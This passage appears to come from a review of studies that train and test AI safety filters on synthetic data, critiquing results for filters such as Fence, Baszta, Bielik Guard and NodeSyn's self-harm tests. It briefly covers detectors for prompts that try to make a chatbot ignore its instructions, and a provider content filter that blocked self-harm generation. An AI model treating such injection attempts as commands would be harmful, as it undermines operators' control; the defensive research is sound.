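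The experiment doesn't show that debate itself is necessary, because the full method uses debate and also rewrites rejected cases, while the version without checks does neither. Two judges who labelled each case without input from the advocate might have worked as well, or even better, because models tend to confirm a label that someone supplies. In one published example, a judge first labelled an explanation of flu vaccine ingredients as health advice, then changed the label after reading the other agents' arguments. The change was probably correct, but the same pressure could lead a judge to accept a wrong label.

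For the main comparison, Mazza and Levi trained models on 1,000 accepted cases per task. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and GPT-5-mini, which wrote the training data.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, prompting only | GPT-4.1-nano, prompting only | GPT-4.1-nano, trained | The same, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 94% | 52% | 96% | 93% |
| Employee privacy | 87% | 70% | 87% | 98% |
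| Following a plan's rules | 92% | 52% | 93% | 98% |
| Health advice | 73% | 80% | 89% | 99% |

Training made the small model about as accurate as GPT-5-mini on three tasks and much more accurate on health advice. The human test sets have only 112 to 200 cases each, so a difference of one or two points is only a few cases. The sets are also partly model-written. In the plan task, a model wrote the plans and a person added the faults.

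The synthetic test overstated accuracy by five to eleven points on three of the four tasks, even though a person had verified its labels. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, reports a similar gap for filters that protect AI agents. It trained the filters on text from 74 open models, and every filter reached an F1 of at least 94% on generated benchmarks. The best filter reached 91.3% on a set adapted from five public sources. Seven models chose the labels for that set by majority vote, so even this lower score measures agreement with other models rather than with people.

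### Generating in one pass or several

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested whether improving the generator's prompt over several rounds helps. They built filters for two internal chatbots at their employer, the bank JPMorgan Chase. One filter detects attempts to make the chatbot ignore its instructions, and the other detects questions outside the chatbot's subject. All the harmless training texts were real user queries, and all the unsafe ones were synthetic.

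That design creates a shortcut, because any sign of machine writing reveals that a text is unsafe. A filter that relied on those signs would do well in training but miss unsafe requests written by people. Fence tries to remove the signs. In each round, a second model is given one real and one synthetic text, guesses which is synthetic and explains why. A third model then rewrites the generator's prompt to avoid whatever made the synthetic text recognizable.

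The researchers also tried improving the second model's prompt during the process, but the model gradually shifted from detecting machine writing to detecting unsafe content. This gave the right answer every time because only the synthetic texts were unsafe, so the researchers kept the prompt fixed.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained one version of a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on text from the full process and another on the same amount of text from a single pass. They tested both on real queries that people had labelled.

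| Filter | Generation | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the subject | one pass | 0.45 | 73% |
| Outside the subject | several rounds | 0.66 | 76% |
| Ignoring instructions | one pass | 0.86 | 92% |
| Ignoring instructions | several rounds | 0.92 | 95% |

The first test has 154 harmless and 46 unsafe queries, so a filter that never flags anything would get a macro-F1 of 0.44 and an accuracy of 77%. The one-pass filter was hardly better. Its scores imply that it caught about two of the unsafe queries and wrongly flagged about ten harmless ones. After several rounds, the filter was substantially better, catching about 22 unsafe queries and wrongly flagging about 24 harmless ones. It still missed about half of the unsafe queries and flagged about one in six harmless ones.

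The other filter's errors fell from about 46 to about 29 in 581 queries. Both results fit the idea that one-pass text contains signs of machine writing that a filter can learn to rely on. Lakara and colleagues didn't test this directly, for example by checking whether the one-pass filter flagged harmless synthetic queries. The results could also be due to several rounds producing more varied or more difficult examples.

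### The missing comparison with human-written training data

Sharma and colleagues, *HaloGuard 1.0*, Mazza and Levi, and Lakara and colleagues all tested their filters on at least some human-written text. Their results show that generated text can be enough to train a useful filter. The experiments that remove one step also show that harmless rules, label checking and repeated prompt revision can each improve synthetic data. However, none of these studies trained a second filter on the same number of human-written examples, so they can't show whether such a filter would have produced fewer false alarms or caught more harm.

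HaloGuard's lead over WildGuard is not clear evidence that synthetic data is better than collected and annotated requests, which made up part of WildGuard's training data. HaloGuard also has a newer base model, and its training data includes nearly 50,000 records from WildGuard. Its results are better evidence for combining generated text with existing collections than for replacing them.

Mazza and Levi could easily have made the missing comparison for at least one task. The health advice benchmark they used contains 5,656 labelled texts, of which they took 20 as examples for the generator and 200 for testing, so they could have trained the same small model on 1,000 of the rest. For chemical weapons, a comparable human-written set would require people to write detailed requests for dangerous information, so builders have a good reason to rely on generated text even if it is somewhat worse.

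## A Polish safety filter tested away from its training data

Correctly labelled training texts can still have the wrong form. Baszta, a Polish safety filter, was trained mostly on statements, but its main out-of-domain test consists of commands to a chatbot. Adding a small amount of synthetic text in command form to the training data seems to have helped. The gain is less impressive than Baszta's developers suggest, because a filter that flags every text would score just as well on the category they highlight. The form of the test texts also matters. In NodeSyn, a Google study, one filter let through 14% of human-written texts about self-harm and 56% of one kind of synthetic query.

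### Statements in training, commands in the test

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built their filter on HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT. The filter gives each text a separate probability for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and each category has its own threshold. Most of the 26,248 training texts came from existing Polish collections.

The test, Gadzi Język, has 520 harmful prompts, 505 of which count as crime. Typical openings include "Devise a strategy" and "Write how". To match this form, the developers had an OpenAI model write harmful commands in Polish. These commands, others built from templates, and some synthetic texts from an earlier version of the pool came to 1,294 texts, or 4.9% of the training data.

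HaloGuard's generator also copies the style of existing prompts, but Baszta's developers copied the style of their own test. The filter will therefore probably do better on this test than on commands in general, even though no test prompt appears word for word in the training data.

### Scores by category

The table gives F1 on Gadzi Język for five versions of Baszta. Version 0.1 is the baseline without synthetic text, and 0.2 has rebalanced data and random misspellings. Version 0.4 adds 340 synthetic crime commands, and 0.5 also adds commands about sex and self-harm. Version 1.0 combines the full synthetic set with new training settings. The third column shows the score of a filter that flags every text in every category.

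| Category | Prompts | Flag everything | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 505 | 0.985 | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Hate | 43 | 0.153 | 0.410 | 0.419 | 0.514 | 0.435 | 0.575 |
| Self-harm | 31 | 0.113 | 0.708 | 0.778 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Sexual content | 18 | 0.067 | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.703 | 0.606 |
| Vulgarity | 4 | 0.015 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.571 |
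| Average (macro-F1) | | 0.267 | 0.569 | 0.603 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.707 |

Górski and colleagues say the 340 crime commands raised the crime score from 0.675 to 0.985. But version 0.2 already scored 0.985 without those commands, and a filter that flagged everything would get the same score.

The low starting score is partly a result of how the developers chose thresholds, which was to search for the one that scored best on the test itself. A threshold of zero flags every prompt, so a full search would have found a score of at least 0.985. The search must have left out very low thresholds, and version 0.1 must have given about half of the crime prompts probabilities below the lowest threshold tried. The jump to 0.985 therefore shows that the probabilities rose, but it doesn't show that the filter learned to tell criminal requests from harmless ones.

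Higher probabilities are still useful, because a working filter needs a threshold well above zero. With the crime commands, the average probability of crime for these prompts rose from 0.19 towards 0.55. But the test has no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities for harmless commands also rose.

Between versions 0.2 and 0.4, no category's score fell, and the scores for hate and sexual content each rose by about ten points. Adding the commands about sex and self-harm then raised the score for sexual content by eight points but lowered hate by eight and self-harm by five. These categories are so small that a few prompts could account for most of the changes.

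Better evidence comes from removing all the synthetic text while keeping everything else the same, which lowered macro-F1 from 0.633 to 0.472. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score poorly in four of the five categories, so this drop is harder to dismiss than the crime result. The drop is still uncertain, because vulgarity has only four prompts but makes up a fifth of the average. The developers also didn't test the same amount of synthetic text in another style, so the benefit may come partly from having more harmful examples.

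### The comparison with other changes

In their discussion, Górski and colleagues put the gain from the synthetic crime text at about 40 points, compared with 4.6 points from fixing an error in loading one of the source collections and 0.4 points across a full sweep of training settings. This comparison overstates the advantage of the synthetic text for several reasons.

The crime scores in the table support a gain of 31 points, not 40. That gain is also for one category, while the other two figures are for the average of five. It adds only 6.2 points to that average. In a more controlled test, removing just the synthetic crime text lowered the average by 4.6 points, the same as the gain from repairing the loading error.

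Górski and colleagues report an out-of-domain spread of 0.4 points across versions 0.1 to 0.3, but versions 0.1 and 0.2 alone differ by 3.4 points on Gadzi Język. The 0.4 figure seems to come from the in-domain test, where the three versions' scores span exactly 0.4 points, from 0.896 to 0.900.

Training choices mattered more out of domain than that figure suggests. Removing all the synthetic text lowered macro-F1 by 16 points, the largest drop in this set of experiments. Replacing the training loss, the formula that penalises wrong predictions, lowered it by about 13 points, and training every layer of HerBERT instead of keeping some fixed lowered it by 5.2.

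### What happens when the test includes harmless text

The developers also tried setting the thresholds on one part of Gadzi Język and testing on the rest. They first rescaled each probability with a temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Here z is the filter's raw score, and a temperature T above 1 moves the probability towards 0.5. For crime, the best temperature was 4.3 and the best threshold was 0.025. A typical harmless text has a z of about −3.3, which gives a probability of 0.32 at that temperature, far above the threshold. With these settings, Baszta flagged every harmless text as crime.

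The developers then retuned the temperatures and thresholds on a mixture that included harmless texts. Baszta now flagged 5.5% of harmless texts from its usual sources, but its macro-F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.700 to 0.496. Most of the high scores in the category table therefore depend on thresholds that nobody could use in practice.

Even with the new thresholds, Baszta flagged 36% of the harmless prompts in the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test that HaloGuard also had trouble with. One possible reason is that every synthetic command in the training data was harmful. Unlike HaloGuard's harmful requests, these commands had no harmless counterparts in the same style, so the filter could have learned to treat the command form as a sign of harm. Running the same prompts through a version trained without the synthetic text would show whether it did. Machine translation and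 doubtful labels in PolyGuardPrompts may also explain some of the false alarms.

The same test gives some evidence that the synthetic text helped. Baszta's F1 fell from 0.570 on plain prompts to 0.551 on prompts that wrapped a request in role-play or fiction, while the F1 of Bielik Guard, a rival Polish filter, fell from 0.512 to 0.425. The difference between the two drops is only borderline significant, and the filters differ in much more than their synthetic data.

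*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter trained on 6,885 texts that over 1,500 volunteers had labelled. Some of the texts were real prompts to Polish chatbots, the kind of text the filter would classify in use. With both filters' thresholds set on the same part of Gadzi Język, Bielik Guard had a macro-F1 of 0.782 and Baszta had 0.712. The gap is too uncertain to show which filter is better, but it gives no sign that Baszta's larger, partly synthetic training set was better.

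Wróbel and colleagues also tested filters on 3,000 real user prompts, most of them harmless. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a third Polish filter, did well on PolyGuardPrompts but much worse on these prompts. The test did not include Baszta.

| Filter | PolyGuardPrompts, F1 | PolyGuardPrompts, harmless flagged | Real prompts, precision | Real prompts, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baszta | 0.562 | 35.7% | not tested | not tested |
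| Bielik Guard | 0.475 | 19.7% | 77.7% | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 0.816 | 7.0% | 31.6% | 4.7% |

HerBERT-PL-Guard had an advantage on PolyGuardPrompts because its training data included Polish translations from the same project. On the real prompts, annotators judged each filter by its own definition of harm. They read only texts that at least one filter had flagged, so how much harm each filter missed is unknown. Bielik Guard also used different thresholds in the two tests. Still, a developer who relied only on PolyGuardPrompts would have chosen the filter that raised about seven times as many false alarms on the real prompts.

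The hand-labelled collection in *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), which includes 200 harmless texts, would have been a better test for Baszta. But Baszta's developers had already put 899 of the collection's 900 texts into the training data. They found the overlap by comparing the texts directly, and discarded the filter's F1 score of 0.997.

### The best in-domain version did worst out of domain

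Górski and colleagues tried two changes to version 1.0. The first gave rare categories more weight in training. The second summarised a text by averaging the representations of all its words, whereas version 1.0 uses the representation of a special marker at the start of the text.

| Version | Macro-F1, in-domain | Macro-F1, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|
| Baszta 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.699 |
| More weight for rare categories | 0.914 | 0.656 |
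| Average of all words | 0.914 | 0.606 |

The version that averages all words has the best in-domain score, 0.9138 against 0.9136 for the other variant. The in-domain texts are mostly statements, like the training data, so a filter can score higher by fitting statements more closely, even if it gets worse at judging commands. Górski and colleagues suggest that the start marker's representation generalizes better to short commands than an average learned mainly from statements. The extra weight for rare categories seems to have made the filter more confident in ways that didn't generalize, and its scores for hate and sexual content each fell by about 14 points.

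The reversal may be partly due to chance. The in-domain scores differ by less than 0.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for version 1.0 on Gadzi Język runs from 0.49 to 0.80. The developers had also chosen version 1.0 for its results on Gadzi Język, which gave it an advantage over the variants. They describe the differences between the versions on four other public tests as within noise. The result shows that in-domain scores did not help in choosing between these versions, but it is weak evidence that raising those scores makes a filter worse elsewhere.

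### Templates in place of blocked requests

Developers often want synthetic data for the categories that generators refuse to write about. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for example, describes using it where real examples are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. Baszta's developers asked for 200 self-harm commands, and the provider's content filter let only 14 through. They then wrote a program that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts into grammatical Polish commands, and did not try to get around the filter.

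Self-harm therefore still has 507 synthetic examples in the final pool, more than any other category. They make up about 41% of its training examples, compared with 11% for sexual content and 7% for crime. The block probably reduced their variety, since a template repeats the same sentence patterns and can produce only what its author thought of. Vidgen and colleagues had banned templated texts as too easy to classify.

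The scores don't show clear damage from the templated commands. The self-harm score fell from 0.800 to 0.750 when the commands were first added, but reached 0.820 in version 1.0. With thresholds for both filters set on the same data, Baszta scored higher than Bielik Guard on self-harm (0.812 to 0.759) and lower on sexual content (0.476 to 0.727). The self-harm scores are based on 31 prompts, and training on templated commands may help more with a test of short, direct commands than with messages from people in distress.

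### The same filters on three kinds of self-harm text

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated queries to test chatbots and filters rather than train them. Their method divides a topic such as self-harm into three levels of subtopics, uses web searches to identify groups of people the topic concerns, and asks a language model to write queries reflecting each group's concerns. They compared these queries with human-written texts and queries from a plain prompt. The table shows the share of self-harm texts that three unnamed filters passed as safe.

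| Filter | Human-written | Plain prompt | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |

Rashid and colleagues treat the high pass rates as a serious weakness in the filters. That would follow if the queries were harmful, but nobody counted how many were. The human reviewers checked only whether the queries were relevant to self-harm, and about 2% were not. A nurse's question about how to assess an old injury would be relevant, but a filter should pass it. Some of NodeSyn's queries do concern researchers and health professionals. The instructions also differed, since the plain prompt told the model to test a safety filter and NodeSyn's did not ask for anything harmful.

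Filter B's 56% could therefore mean that it missed more than half of a set of harmful queries, or that more than half of the queries were harmless and it correctly passed them. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the published figures aren't enough to determine where.

Filter B passed slightly fewer of the plain-prompt queries than of the human texts, so the gap is not simply one between human and machine writing. The human texts also seem to differ in form. They are probably posts to Reddit forums about suicide and depression, from the collection in Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection*. A post that openly describes suicidal thoughts is easier to recognise than an indirect question, and it isn't a request to a chatbot.

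The ranking of the filters also depends on the source of the texts. Filter C let through the fewest plain-prompt queries but the most human posts. Testing it only on plain-prompt queries would suggest that it misses 2% of self-harm content, while testing it on human posts would suggest 40%. To choose between these filters, a developer would need texts of all three kinds, each labeled by a person as harmful or harmless, with enough harmless ones to measure false alarms.
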